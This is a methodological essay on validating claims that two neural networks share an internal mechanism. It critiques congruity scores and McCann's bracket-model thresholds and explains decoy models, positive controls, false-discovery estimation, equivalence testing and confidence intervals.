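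The average score of 0.43 among the four hand-designed sorting algorithms, given in the first section, seems to include each algorithm's comparison with itself. If the four self-comparisons score close to 1, the twelve comparisons between different algorithms average only about 0.24, so the score can probably detect finer differences than the 0.43 average suggests.

Sun and Toneva then applied the congruity score to indirect-object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Earlier circuit studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium, and a different one across Pythia sizes. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by intervening on components outside the published circuits, and compared hidden states on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This matches the earlier studies, except for unexplained higher scores in two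 pairs, Pythia-160m with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410m with GPT-2 small.

The match could also come from the tokenizer or training data, which Pythia models share with each other but not with GPT-2. Either could make hidden states more alike within a family, so the score might reflect the models' family rather than their mechanism. A better test would use two models from the same family that are known to solve a task differently.

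Scores from different experiments are also hard to compare. Sun and Toneva measured congruity between GPT-2 predicting ordinary text and GPT-2 naming parts of speech. The control, which covered all types of token, had a congruity of 0.48. That is higher than the average among sorting algorithms, even though predicting text and naming parts of speech are plainly different tasks.

### What the guarantees cover

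Sun and Toneva prove two bounds that connect the similarity of hidden states to the distance between interpretations. Slightly simplified, the upper bound is

$$d_{\text{interp}}\le \kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+\text{slack}$$

where $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the distance between the two sets of implementations and $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two models' hidden states. Each $\kappa$ is the diameter of one set, meaning the largest distance between any two implementations of the same interpretation. The slack covers differences between the models' outputs and the imperfect way in which hidden states summarise circuits.

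The diameters limit how small this bound can be. In the example on a line, the diameters are 1 and 3, so the bound is at least 4 even when the hidden states are identical, although the true distance is 2. Similar hidden states guarantee similar interpretations only if each interpretation has little room for variation.

The lower bound is

$$d_{\text{interp}}\ge \frac{d_{\text{repr}}-\text{slack}}{\mathrm{Lip}+1}$$

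Here the slack has fewer terms. Lip limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the hidden states. If the hidden states differ by more than the slack, the interpretations must also differ. This bound has no diameters, so the theory is more useful for proving that two models differ than for proving that they match.

### When models that look alike may only have faced a weak test

Congruity is high when the test finds no difference, which can happen because the test is poor. If the distances were noise, each comparison would be a coin toss, and 100 rounds would give an average congruity of about 0.94. Using too few sentences, or hidden states from an uninformative layer, could push the congruity of a real comparison toward that value. To show that two models are close enough to count as the same, researchers need an equivalence test, for which they first state how large a difference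 would matter.

The score of 0.01 between sorting and counting shows that congruity can reject a false match, but only for those hand-designed models and that task. For two language models, the researcher would have to show that congruity rejects a false match with the same sentences, layers and number of variants.

How the researcher makes variants matters as much as the number of sentences. Suppose one model's variants are 0.1 apart and the other model is 0.5 away from them. The variants are always closer to one another than to the other model, so congruity is 0. If the researcher perturbs the unimportant components more severely, the variants might be about 0.5 apart, and congruity would approach 1 even though neither original model has changed.

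McCann's bracket models could easily fall into the first case. Ablating the two nearly idle heads in seed 0 would produce variants almost identical to the original, so any separately trained seed would look different by comparison. To interpret the score, a researcher would need to apply perturbations of the same strength to a pair of models known to match and to a pair known to differ.

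## Building a decoy model

McCann built one decoy for the bracket model and scored it on two of the four bars.

### McCann's decoy

The decoy is a copy of seed 0 with one matrix changed. Seed 0 reads depth from the residual stream with a matrix that has a row of 64 numbers for each depth from 0 to 8. The dot product of a row with the residual stream is the score for that depth, and a softmax turns the nine scores into probabilities. McCann made the decoy like this:

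1. Copy every weight of seed 0.
2. Average the rows for depths 0 and 1, and use the average for both.
3. Do the same for depths 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 6 and 7. Depth 8 has no partner, so its row presumably stays as it was.

Suppose that after "((", seed 0 gives depth 2 a score of 20 and depth 3 a score of 8. The decoy gives both depths a score of 14, so its scores don't distinguish them.

| Bar | Threshold | Seed 0 | Decoy |
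|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural (100,000 samples) | below 10⁻⁴ | 2.32 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.26 × 10⁻¹ |
| Parametric | below 10⁻³ | 0 | 0.357 |
| Causal | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | not reported |
| Predictive | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | not reported |

McCann gives the ratio of the two behavioural scores as 977 and concludes that the bars together distinguish the real model from the decoy.

The decoy's behavioural score follows almost entirely from its design, although McCann's paper doesn't include the calculation. Two depths with the same score get the same probability, so the right one can't get more than ½. The divergence on the depth output is then at least −ln ½ = ln 2, or about 0.693. The other two outputs are unchanged and contribute almost nothing, so the average over the three is about

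$$\frac{\ln 2}{3}\approx 0.231$$

The reported score is 0.226. The small shortfall can only come from positions where the depth is 8, because positions at every other depth each contribute at least ln 2. They would have to make up at least 2% of the sample, which seems plausible for a test set that includes deep nests. The factor of 977 therefore reflects seed 0's divergence more than the decoy's error. Halving seed 0's divergence would roughly double the factor without changing how wrong the decoy is.

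The weight error is equally predictable. Averaging two rows moves each entry by half the difference between it and its paired entry, so an error of 0.357 means that paired entries typically differed by about 1.3.

### What this decoy can and cannot show

The decoy shows that a model can fail the two thresholds. This is worth checking because a bug in the code could make every model look the same. But the decoy is a weak test of whether the thresholds can detect a different mechanism.

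First, the decoy gives wrong answers. It can't beat chance at choosing between the two depths in a pair, so it gets the depth wrong about half the time, and a few dozen test strings would expose it. A test for a shared mechanism has to do more than measure accuracy, but measuring accuracy is enough to expose this decoy. However, using the behavioural threshold as a pass-or-fail test doesn't separate the two models, since seed 0 also misses it.

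The decoy's interior is also identical to seed 0's. The same head averages the brackets, the same MLP turns the average into a depth, and the residual stream contains the same numbers at every site. If sharing a mechanism means tracking depth in the same way, the decoy shares seed 0's mechanism and differs only in how it outputs the result. A sparse autoencoder trained on seed 0 would work exactly as well on the decoy without any rotation, which would correctly indicate that the two models track depth in the same way.

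The weight error doesn't separate the decoy from honest models. After McCann's refined alignment, the other seeds in Cohort A have slightly lower errors than the decoy's 0.357 (0.298 at worst), but before it their errors are higher. The fully independent seeds in Cohort B score 6.8 to 8.6. Ranking the models by weight error would therefore put the decoy, which confuses neighbouring depths, closer to seed 0 than any independently trained model that gets them right. McCann attributes the categorical part of the distinction to the parametric bar, but seed 0 scores zero only because it is compared with itself.

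The missing causal and predictive scores would have been more informative, and computing them takes only ten ablations. The decoy might well pass, because its largest ablation effect probably still comes from the head that tracks depth, and one large matching effect can push the correlation above 0.99. Whether passing would count as a false acceptance depends on whether the claim covers the readout of depth or only its calculation.

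### Five kinds of decoy

Different decoys expose different false matches. The last one in this table is the most demanding, because it gives the right answers.

| Decoy | Recipe | False match it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | use the same architecture and inputs with random weights | the score comes from the inputs or from a flexible map |
| Network trained on another task | keep the inputs and change the labels | the score comes from the data or from training in general |
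| Noise with matched statistics | draw random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations | the score depends only on how the activations vary |
| Edited copy | change one known part of a trained model | the test overlooks a local change |
| Behaviour-matched model | build a different algorithm that gives the same outputs | the test measures behaviour and nothing else |

An untrained network takes almost no work to build, and how informative it is as a decoy depends on the test. *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (Lu, Schmidt and Zhao) used one as a control for a two-layer transformer that adds 1 to a binary number. The hypothesis has three variables at each position: the input bit, a carry that is 1 if every lower bit is 1, and the output, which is the XOR of the two. For 1011, the carries from left to right are 0, 1, 1, 1 and the output is 1100. With 16-bit numbers,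 interchange intervention accuracy was 0.98 for the bit, 0.96 for the carry and 0.97 for the output. On an untrained transformer, the same search scored 0.50 or 0.51 on all three, which is chance.

That control was easy to pass because Lu and colleagues allowed only rotations and swapped only one direction out of 128. An untrained network gets the sums wrong, and swapping one direction can do little to correct them. The same control is much harder to pass with a non-linear map, as the results for the random Pythia models showed.

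Lu and colleagues also kept the trained network and changed the hypothesis, replacing the final XOR with AND or OR. The score for the output fell to 0.52 with AND and 0.54 with OR, while the scores for the bit and the carry stayed at 0.98 and 0.96. The unchanged scores are hard to reconcile with the published formula, which compares the network's final output with the algorithm's. If a swap sets the bit to 1 and the carry is 0, an algorithm ending in AND predicts 0, but a network that computes XOR outputs 1. So the bit's score should have fallen too, unless the team scored it against something other than the altered algorithm.

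This control has the same weakness as McCann's decoy. An algorithm that ends in AND can't add 1 correctly, so comparing outputs would already rule it out. A harder control would get the right sums in another way, for example by finding the last 0 in the number, then flipping it and every bit after it. This also turns 1011 into 1100, but the intermediate variable is the position of the last 0 instead of a carry at each position.

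A network trained on another task makes a useful decoy because it has the general properties of a trained network. The researcher should keep the inputs the same, so that any agreement due to the inputs remains, and choose a task that doesn't need the claimed mechanism. For the bracket model, the decoy could report which bracket appeared three positions earlier, which involves no counting. Reporting how many square brackets have appeared so far would be a poor choice, because a network might do this by averaging and then multiplying by the length, as seed 0 does for depth.

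Unrelated tasks are harder to find for language models. Sun and Toneva took the congruity of 0.48 between GPT-2 predicting text and GPT-2 naming parts of speech, and broke it down by the type of token to be predicted. Articles and prepositions were no different from the average, but full stops and similar marks, closing brackets, and closing quotation marks scored significantly higher. They suggest that predicting these tokens depends more on grammar, as naming parts of speech does. If they are right, the two tasks share some of their computation, and GPT-2 predicting text is not a clean decoy for GPT-2 naming parts of speech.

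Matched noise is the only entry in the table that isn't a network. The researcher measures the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the real activations, finds a matrix $L$ with $LL^\top=\Sigma$, and generates

$$x=\mu+Lz$$

where the entries of $z$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. In two dimensions, for instance,

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

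and with μ = 0 the draw z = (1, −1) becomes x = (2, 0). Such noise exposed the explained-variance scores on the bracket model. It has no weights or outputs, so it can't test any of the four bars.

An edited copy lets the researcher choose exactly what differs. McCann edited a matrix by hand, but a researcher can also edit a model by training it further on altered data. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues made their backdoored digit classifier this way, with the black diamond on only 10% of the extra training images. For a test that compares outputs, this copy is a much better decoy than McCann's because it behaves almost normally unless an image contains the diamond. But it probably keeps most of the original mechanism and adds another, so it is relevant to the claim that two models work alike on every input. If the claim covers only ordinary digits, a test should not be expected to reject it.

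Some edited copies are closer to positive controls than to decoys. If a researcher fixed seed 0's two nearly idle heads at their average output and deleted their weights, the copy would still do the task in the same way, but it would very probably fail the parametric bar.

### Right answers from a different mechanism

*Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* notes that infinitely many algorithms compute any given function on a finite set of inputs, which makes equal outputs the weakest form of equivalence. Most of these algorithms are useless for building a behaviour-matched decoy because they only add steps that change nothing. The researcher needs one whose intermediate steps differ in a way that the claim being tested rules out.

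The pair of networks from He and colleagues in the first section shows how exact the match in behaviour can be. Their recurrent network has four units, each 0 or 1. At every update, each unit becomes 1 if an odd number of the other three are 1, and then noise sometimes flips it. Write x₁ to x₄ for the starting values and ⊕ for XOR. Without noise, units 2, 3 and 4 after one update are

$$x_1\oplus x_3\oplus x_4,\qquad x_1\oplus x_2\oplus x_4,\qquad x_1\oplus x_2\oplus x_3$$

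At the second update, unit 1 takes the XOR of all three values. Each of x₂, x₃ and x₄ appears twice and cancels, while x₁ appears three times, so unit 1 returns to its starting value.

The other network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, so after two updates, unit 3 holds the starting value of unit 1. Both networks return the input, but the first does so by spreading it over three units and recombining it.

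Only the noise remains to be matched. If a unit is right with probability p, its fidelity is 2p − 1, and fidelities multiply when the errors are independent. The recurrent units are right with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85, and each copying unit with a probability of 0.697, which gives

$$0.56\times0.60\times0.66\times0.70\approx0.155,\qquad 0.394^2\approx0.155$$

Both networks therefore return the input bit about 57.8% of the time. He et al. prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network in their setting has a feed-forward counterpart of this kind. The outputs match only at that delay, so a researcher might be able to tell the networks apart by comparing outputs at other delays, without looking inside.

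Transformers need a different method, and one option is to compile the algorithm directly into the weights. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that does this from a short, readable program, so the researcher knows the algorithm from the start. *Tracr* predicts that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way, but a bracket task should be within reach. The bigger problem for a decoy is that compiled models look very different from trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of their weights and activations are zero, and that no two features share directions. A test could reject a compiled decoy for its zeros alone, and still accept a trained network with the same algorithm.

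Gupta and colleagues get around this by training an ordinary-looking transformer to follow a known algorithm. They assign each variable of the algorithm to a component, such as an attention head, then train on three losses at once:

- The behaviour loss rewards the right answer on ordinary inputs.
- The interchange loss swaps an assigned component's output between two inputs and rewards the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap.
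- The strictness loss swaps the output of a component that has no assigned variable, and rewards the network for keeping its original answer.

With $y_b$ for the right answer on input $b$, and $N_{b\leftarrow s}$ for the network's output after an unassigned component takes its value from input $s$, the strictness loss is

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\;N_{b\leftarrow s}\big)$$

The third loss, the strictness loss, makes the ground truth trustworthy. Suppose the target is 3x + 2 and the network adds up three components, which compute 3x + 2, x and −x. Only the first has an assigned variable. The answer is always right, and swapping the first component always has the predicted effect, because the other two cancel. But replacing the second component's value at x = 1 with its value at x = 5 raises the answer by 4, so the network computes something the algorithm doesn't describe. Training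 without the strictness loss can produce networks like this. In the team's tests, some unassigned components in these networks had large effects on the output, while unassigned components in strictly trained networks had much smaller effects.

The collection has 86 models: 85 based on compiled programs, and one that completes names in sentences. To test how realistic the models are, Gupta and colleagues removed components in the same way from strictly trained, compiled and normally trained models. On 11 tasks, the strictly trained models' accuracy tracked the normal models' accuracy more closely than the compiled models' did. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics card. The name-completion model has a 64-dimensional residual stream and 16-dimensional heads, the same as McCann's bracket model, so a bracket decoy of the right size seems practical to train.

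For that decoy, a researcher could use an algorithm that counts opening and closing brackets separately and then subtracts:

1. Assign the number of opening brackets so far to one first-layer head, the number of closing brackets to another, and the subtraction to the first MLP.
2. Train with the three losses on McCann's strings, including the labels for bracket type and validity.
3. Check that the model passes the behavioural bar against seed 0. If it doesn't, the other bars have nothing to prove.
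4. Check that swaps on the two counting heads have the predicted effects, and that swaps on unassigned components have none.
5. Align the model with seed 0 and run the rest of the battery.

The two models should give the same depth for every string but respond differently to a swap. With "((" as the base and "()" as the source, swapping the output of the depth head in seed 0 changes the depth from 2 to 0. In the decoy, swapping the opening count changes the depth from 2 to 1, because the closing count is still 0. A test that accepts this pair can't distinguish one running balance from two separate counts.

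Whether the test should distinguish the two models depends on the claim. If the claim is only that both models count brackets instead of matching them up, the two-count model supports it, and a suitable decoy would have to pair each closing bracket with its opener. The researcher therefore has to decide exactly what the claim is before building the decoy.

The strict training method fixes what each head or MLP contributes, but not how the neurons inside an MLP compute it, so two models with different assigned algorithms could still do similar things at a finer level. The strictness loss also applies only to training inputs, so the unassigned components may affect the answer on other inputs.

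Sun and Toneva used this method to make the variants of their sorting and counting programs, which can serve as decoys for one another. A list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 is a permutation exactly when no number repeats, so the counting programs only have to check for duplicates, not sort the list. But 96% accuracy is too low for McCann's battery, because two models that are each wrong on 4% of lists could disagree on up to 8% of them. The pair would then fail the behavioural bar before the other bars were applied.

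Ordinary training sometimes produces a usable pair without extra work. He et al. examined three instruction-tuned models from one family that name a country's capital with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two attention heads for swaps to succeed more than 90% of the time, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion each need exactly three. These counts come with statistical guarantees that cover every head in each model. Pairing the two-head model with either of the others can therefore show whether a test detects a difference in circuit size. Such a pair is a weaker decoy for claims about algorithms, because three heads in one model might share the work that two do in the other.

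### A decoy that beat a lenient test

A decoy from outside the literature on comparing models shows what happens when a test checks for the parts of a mechanism but not the connection between them. Kanai (*A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, 2026) wanted a way to find the part of a network that takes in activity from many specialised systems, transforms it, and sends it back to them. According to global workspace theory, a part like this makes information consciously available.

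Kanai simulated a network of 64 nodes and built four of them to do this job. The other 60 were 48 nodes in specialised groups, four that mostly send, four that mostly receive, and a densely connected hub of four. The "split" decoy consisted of two senders and two receivers, with no substantial route from the receivers to the senders. It could take in and send out a lot, but what it sent had almost nothing to do with what it received.

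The lenient test measured how strongly a set of four nodes receives input from the rest of the network and how strongly it affects the rest, then combined the two. The decoy scored 4.107 and the planted set 3.074, so the wrong set ranked higher. When Kanai required activity to pass through the set, the decoy scored 0.245 and the planted set 3.242. The two tests use different scales, so the reversal in order matters more than the size of the drop in the decoy's score.

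A set with two nodes is enough to show how the stricter test works. Let $B$ describe how outside activity enters the set, $A$ how activity moves inside it, and $C$ how it leaves:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\a&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first node receives input, the second sends output, and a is the strength of the link from the first to the second. Activity that enters and leaves without an internal step contributes CB = 0, and activity that takes one internal step contributes CAB = a. Without the link, nothing gets through, even though both nodes still work. Kanai collects these products for paths of different lengths in one large matrix and measures the matrix's strength.

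The full score also takes account of how many independent routes a set provides and how widely they reach:

$$\text{score}=\text{capacity}\times\text{alignment}\times\frac{\text{effective routes}}{4}\times\text{breadth}$$

Capacity is the most that could pass through if the incoming and outgoing directions matched as well as possible. Alignment is the share of that capacity that actually passes through. Breadth measures how evenly the routes connect the specialised groups.

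| Set of four nodes | Capacity | Alignment | Effective routes | Breadth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 3.699 | 0.978 | 3.839 | 0.934 | 3.242 |
| Split decoy | 2.775 | 0.145 | 2.961 | 0.825 | 0.245 |
| Dense hub | 2.882 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 0.926 | 0.668 |

The split decoy fails on alignment, while the hub fails for an unrelated reason. It passes on plenty of activity, but all through a single route. Testing only the hub would have given no evidence that the score can detect a missing connection. Kanai also added the missing route to the split decoy and found that its score rose continuously as the route got stronger. This is good evidence that the missing route caused the low score, rather than some accidental property of those four nodes.

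This experiment compared sets of nodes within a simulated network, not pairs of trained models, so it doesn't directly test McCann's bars. The lenient test was a deliberately naive baseline, and Kanai designed the decoy to expose it. But the same design would make a good decoy for the bracket model. A researcher could copy seed 0's depth head into the two-count model, freeze it, and use the strictness loss to train the rest of the network not to use its output. The decoy would contain seed 0's depth signal and give seed 0's answers, but the answers wouldn't depend on the signal. A test for matching representations could easily accept this model, while swapping the frozen head's output would show that the head has no effect on the answers.

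## Setting thresholds and reaching a verdict

A threshold has to accept true matches as well as reject false ones, so a researcher should score both decoys and positive controls (pairs of models known to be equivalent) before choosing it. Suppose that after alignment, five equivalent pairs of bracket models have weight errors between 0.002 and 0.02, and ten decoys have errors between 0.2 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.05 separates the two groups. A threshold of 0.001 would reject every equivalent pair, and one of 0.5 would probably accept several decoys. If the two ranges overlapped, no threshold would separate the groups, and the researcher would need a different measurement.

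McCann fixed the thresholds before the analysis but didn't derive them from controls, so we don't know how two equivalent models, or two unrelated ones, would score against them. The limit of 10⁻⁴ on the KL divergence is supposed to be low enough that doubling the test set would reveal no new disagreements. The limit of 10⁻³ on the weight error is supposed to be about 1% of a typical weight. McCann gives no reason for requiring a correlation of 0.99.

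*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports how often a test accepts known false candidates and how often it accepts known true ones. One experiment tested linear maps between the internal states of Pythia models. The first test accepted a map if either the map's R² on held-out data or the linear CKA between the two sets of states was above 0.5. It accepted 12 of 20 false maps. Randomly rotating the map lowered R² to about −0.96 but left CKA unchanged, because CKA doesn't depend on the map. A second test changed one model's state, carried the change through the map to the other model, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. It rejected all the false maps and accepted all four genuine ones.

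### A scrambled copy

The simplest positive control for McCann's battery is a copy of one model, disguised by the symmetries that the alignment search is meant to undo:

1. Copy seed 0, then shuffle the heads within each layer and the neurons within each MLP.
2. Rotate the vectors inside each head, and rescale each neuron's input by a random positive factor and its output by the inverse.
3. Rotate the residual stream, along with everything that reads from it or writes to it, including the input weights, output weights and position signal.
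4. Check that the outputs haven't changed.
5. Run the alignment search with the same settings as for real pairs, then apply every bar.

The copy should pass all the thresholds. If it still had a weight error of 0.3, the search would have missed a perfect match, so the errors of 0.26 to 0.30 between seeds would not be evidence that their weights differ. If the ablation correlation were clearly below 1, the search would have paired some heads wrongly, because the symmetries don't change what any head contributes.

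McCann aligned seed 0 with itself almost perfectly, but doesn't mention scrambling the copy first. If the copy wasn't scrambled, the right alignment was to leave the residual stream unchanged. Half of the 32 starting configurations already do that, so a search that couldn't find a rotation could then have passed this test.

Even a scrambled copy is an easy control, because its error falls to zero at the right alignment, while two seeds that share a mechanism would match only approximately. A harder control would be to train the copy for a while longer before scrambling it. McCann had a similar pair, seed 0 after 30,000 and after 58,000 training steps. An SAE transferred between these checkpoints with an explained variance of 0.90 to 0.95 without a rotation and 0.98 to 0.999 with one, but McCann doesn't report the pair's results on the four thresholds. If the later checkpoint failed the weight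 threshold against the earlier one, that threshold would probably be too strict for separately trained seeds, though the mechanism might also have changed during training.

Another option is to plant a known mechanism in artificial data, as *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) does to check its criteria for comparing language models with brain recordings. The planted feature predicted held-out artificial recordings with a score of 0.987, 0.895 above the best control, and removing the mechanism reduced the score by 0.266. The criteria can therefore detect a shared mechanism, at least in clean data.

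### How little one rejected decoy establishes

Suppose a test accepts a share p of the decoys in some population. The probability that it rejects n independent decoys in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Decoys tested, all rejected | Upper bound on the false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
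| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

McCann's single decoy is in the first row. A battery that rejects it could still accept 19 out of every 20 decoys. The same formula applies to positive controls, so a battery that accepts ten out of ten equivalent pairs could have a false-rejection rate of 26%.

The bound assumes that the decoys are independent. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also tests whether a few variables are enough to describe a physical system. It requires the variables to predict their own future, a criterion called closure, and to preserve certain observable quantities. Together the two criteria rejected all 72 false descriptions, which gives a bound of 4%. But the 72 seem to consist of three kinds of false description, each applied to 24 systems. Closure alone accepted 47 of the 72, about what we would expect if it nearly always accepted two of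 the kinds and rejected the third. If decoys of one kind nearly always pass or fail together, the effective n is closer to 3 and the bound is closer to 63%.

The bound also applies only to the population the decoys came from. If a researcher built 59 decoys by averaging different rows of seed 0's depth matrix, rejecting them all would provide no information about a model that counts brackets differently.

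Rejecting every decoy doesn't guarantee that the accepted candidates are right, either. In another experiment, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* labels an SAE feature with a word if the feature is active unusually often just before that word. This test rejected all 16 false features. But when the researchers removed 405 of the accepted features one at a time, only 45% of the removals had the expected effect on predicting the feature's word, compared with 0.5% for control features. The labels carry some information, but they are weak evidence about what any single feature does. The removal test may also miss real effects, since its positive controls worked in only two of the four settings.

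### Estimating the share of false matches

A researcher who tests many candidates, such as hundreds of SAE features, can also use decoys to estimate how many accepted matches are false. The method comes from proteomics, where researchers identify protein fragments by comparing their mass spectra with a database of known sequences. *Current challenges in software solutions for mass spectrometry-based quantitative proteomics* credits Moore and colleagues with the original idea and Elias and Gygi with the first extensive description. In *Target-Decoy Search Strategy for Mass Spectrometry-Based Proteomics*, Elias and Gygi (2010) explain that the researcher adds necessarily wrong sequences to the database, often by reversing real ones. If a wrong match is equally likely to land on a real or an artificial sequence, the number of matches to artificial sequences estimates the number of wrong matches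 to real ones.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, apply this idea to claims about where a language model makes its mistakes, such as on long inputs. They create decoys by shuffling the labels that mark an input as long or short. If $R$ of $L$ real candidates and $D$ of $K$ decoys pass some threshold, they estimate the false share of the accepted candidates as

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D}{\max(1,R)}$$

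To use this on two bracket models, a researcher could compare 512 real SAE features and 1,024 decoy features from an unrelated network. If 300 real features and 60 decoys have a match above some threshold, about 30 of the 300 matches are probably false, or 10%, because there are half as many real features as decoys. If 240 real features and 12 decoys pass a stricter threshold, the estimate falls to 6/240, or 2.5%.

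The decoys must be as likely to match by chance as the real features. If all the real SAEs started from the same initial weights, the decoy SAE should start from them too. Otherwise the decoys would match too rarely, and the estimate would be too low.

Even with suitable decoys, keeping the estimate below 1% doesn't keep the true rate below 1%. He, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy*, prove this with a simple case. Suppose every match is wrong. Half of the time, the highest-scoring match is to a real sequence. A threshold just below that score accepts one real match and no decoys, so the estimated false share is 0/1 = 0 and the researcher accepts a false match. On average, at least 50% of what this procedure accepts is false. They show that adding 1 to the number of decoys fixes the problem when wrong matches are independent of one another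 and equally likely to be real or artificial:

$$\frac{D+1}{R}$$

With this correction, a 1% limit requires at least 100 accepted matches. McCann compares only four pairs of seeds in each cohort, so even if all four pairs passed and no decoy did, the estimate would still be 1/4. The method suits long lists of features much better than a verdict on one pair of models.

Using too few decoys can also lead to false findings. Repantis and colleagues shuffled a model's errors so that every reported pattern would be false, and set a 10% limit on the estimated share of false patterns. Their procedure selected at least one false pattern 40.4% of the time with 41 decoys and 9.8% of the time with 1,000. Requiring the pattern to recur in held-out data reduced these rates to 16.8% with 41 decoys and 3.7% with 1,000.

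### When no difference appears

Repantis and colleagues' procedure found no patterns in two public benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that there were none. They simulated data with one real pattern, a difference of 10 percentage points in the error rate. With the benchmarks' sample sizes, the procedure confirmed the pattern in only 1.5% to 3.7% of simulations. To be confirmed in 80% of simulations, the difference had to be about 37 points for one benchmark and 47 for the other.

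An equivalence test doesn't treat a failure to find a difference between two models as a match, because it reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher first states a margin, the largest difference that would still count as a match. The test then has to rule out differences beyond the margin in either direction. With a 5% error rate for each direction, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely inside the margin.

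Suppose a researcher ablates the depth head in two seeds and sets a margin of 0.5 on the difference between the rises in loss. On 25 batches of strings, the average difference is 0.3 and the standard deviation between batches is 2:

| Batches | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | −0.38 to 0.98 | no | not shown |
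| 400 | 0.1 | 0.14 to 0.46 | yes | yes |

The second row assumes that the average and standard deviation stay the same with more data. With 25 batches, the researcher can't establish either a difference or a match. With 400, the seeds differ detectably, but by less than the margin. The researcher should use controls to set the margin. If lightly retrained copies of a model differ from it by up to 0.2 and decoys differ by at least 2, then 0.5 is defensible.

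McCann's claim that the rotations between Pythia seeds are "statistically indistinguishable" from random ones also rests on a test that found no difference. Showing equivalence would require a margin, such as the largest gap between the two eigenvalue distributions at which the rotations would still count as random.

### The interval around a correlation of 0.694

For seeds 0 and 1, McCann reports a correlation of 0.694 between ablation effects, measured over ten components. Fisher's method gives a confidence interval for a correlation $r$ over $n$ points. It first converts $r$ to a scale on which sampling errors are roughly normal:

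$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here z is 0.856 and the standard error is 1/√7, or 0.378. The 95% interval is 0.856 ± 1.96 × 0.378, which runs from 0.115 to 1.596. Converting the ends back to correlations gives 0.11 and 0.92.

The interval lies well below 0.99, so the failure doesn't appear to be due to chance. But it includes both very weak and strong correlations. The intervals for seeds 2 and 4 run from about −0.13 to 0.87 and from −0.16 to 0.87, so we can't rule out a correlation of zero for those seeds. The differences between the four pairs are far too small to rank them.

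With only ten components, an observed correlation just above the threshold is also not enough to establish a pass. The correlation would have to be at least 0.998 for the whole interval to lie above 0.99.

These intervals are only a rough guide, because Fisher's method assumes that the ten points are an independent random sample from a population in which predicted and measured effects are jointly normal. The ten components are presumably the model's full set of eight heads and two MLPs rather than a sample. Their effects are also far from normal, since one head's is 23 and several are close to zero. If the claim is only about these ten components, the relevant uncertainty comes from the strings used to measure the effects and from the pairing of heads. A researcher could estimate the uncertainty due to the strings by repeating the ablations on new ones.

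### Combining bars

McCann intends the bars to work together, so that a pair must pass all of them. Requiring every bar can only lower the false-acceptance rate and raise the false-rejection rate. How much each rate changes depends on whether the bars make the same mistakes. Suppose there are three bars, each of which accepts 10% of decoys and rejects 5% of true matches:

| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
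|---|---|---|
| one bar alone | 10% | 5% |
| all three, with independent errors | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| all three, but they are the same measurement | 10% | 5% |
| any one of the three, with independent errors | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The third row shows why counting bars is misleading. Between seeds, McCann's causal and predictive bars use the same measurement, so failing both should count as one failure. A rule like the one in the last row let 12 of the 20 false maps through, because a high CKA was enough for a map to pass.

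A criterion is worth including if it rejects a decoy that the others accept. Kanai added criteria one at a time and reported which false candidate each one removed. Requiring activity to pass through a set of nodes removed the split decoy, and a stricter measure of breadth also lowered the score of a random set of outlying nodes to 0.114, compared with 3.242 for the planted set.

The case for combining criteria is weaker in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*. It reports scores on both criteria for three false descriptions of one physical system. All three fail to preserve the observable quantities, and one also fails closure. Preservation alone would have rejected all three, so these decoys don't show that closure is needed. A better decoy for that purpose would preserve the observable quantities but fail to predict its own future.

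The same experiments show a drawback of strict criteria. The combined criteria accepted all 24 true descriptions when the researchers supplied them directly, but only 17 of 24 when an algorithm had to estimate them from the system. A battery for comparing models could easily have the same problem, because the alignment is also an estimate.

### Fixing the rules before the scores are known

A threshold fixed in advance means little if other parts of the test can change after a failure. McCann describes the framework as pre-registered, and the numerical thresholds do seem to have stayed the same. But the paper describes four other departures from an earlier plan:

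- integrated gradients replaced attribution patching as the predictor for the causal bar after attribution patching failed
- the trained seed 0 replaced a handwritten program as the reference
- the behavioural test used 10 million samples instead of 100 million
- weight decay replaced another form of regularisation, which would have kept the loss too high for any model to meet the behavioural bar

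McCann calls the last change the project's only deviation from the plan, although the paper discloses the others too. Using fewer samples makes a score slightly less precise, and changing the regularisation changes the model rather than the test. The first two changes are more serious because they turned three demanding within-seed tests into tests that seed 0 couldn't fail. A researcher who replaces a broken predictor should check that the new one can still reject a decoy.

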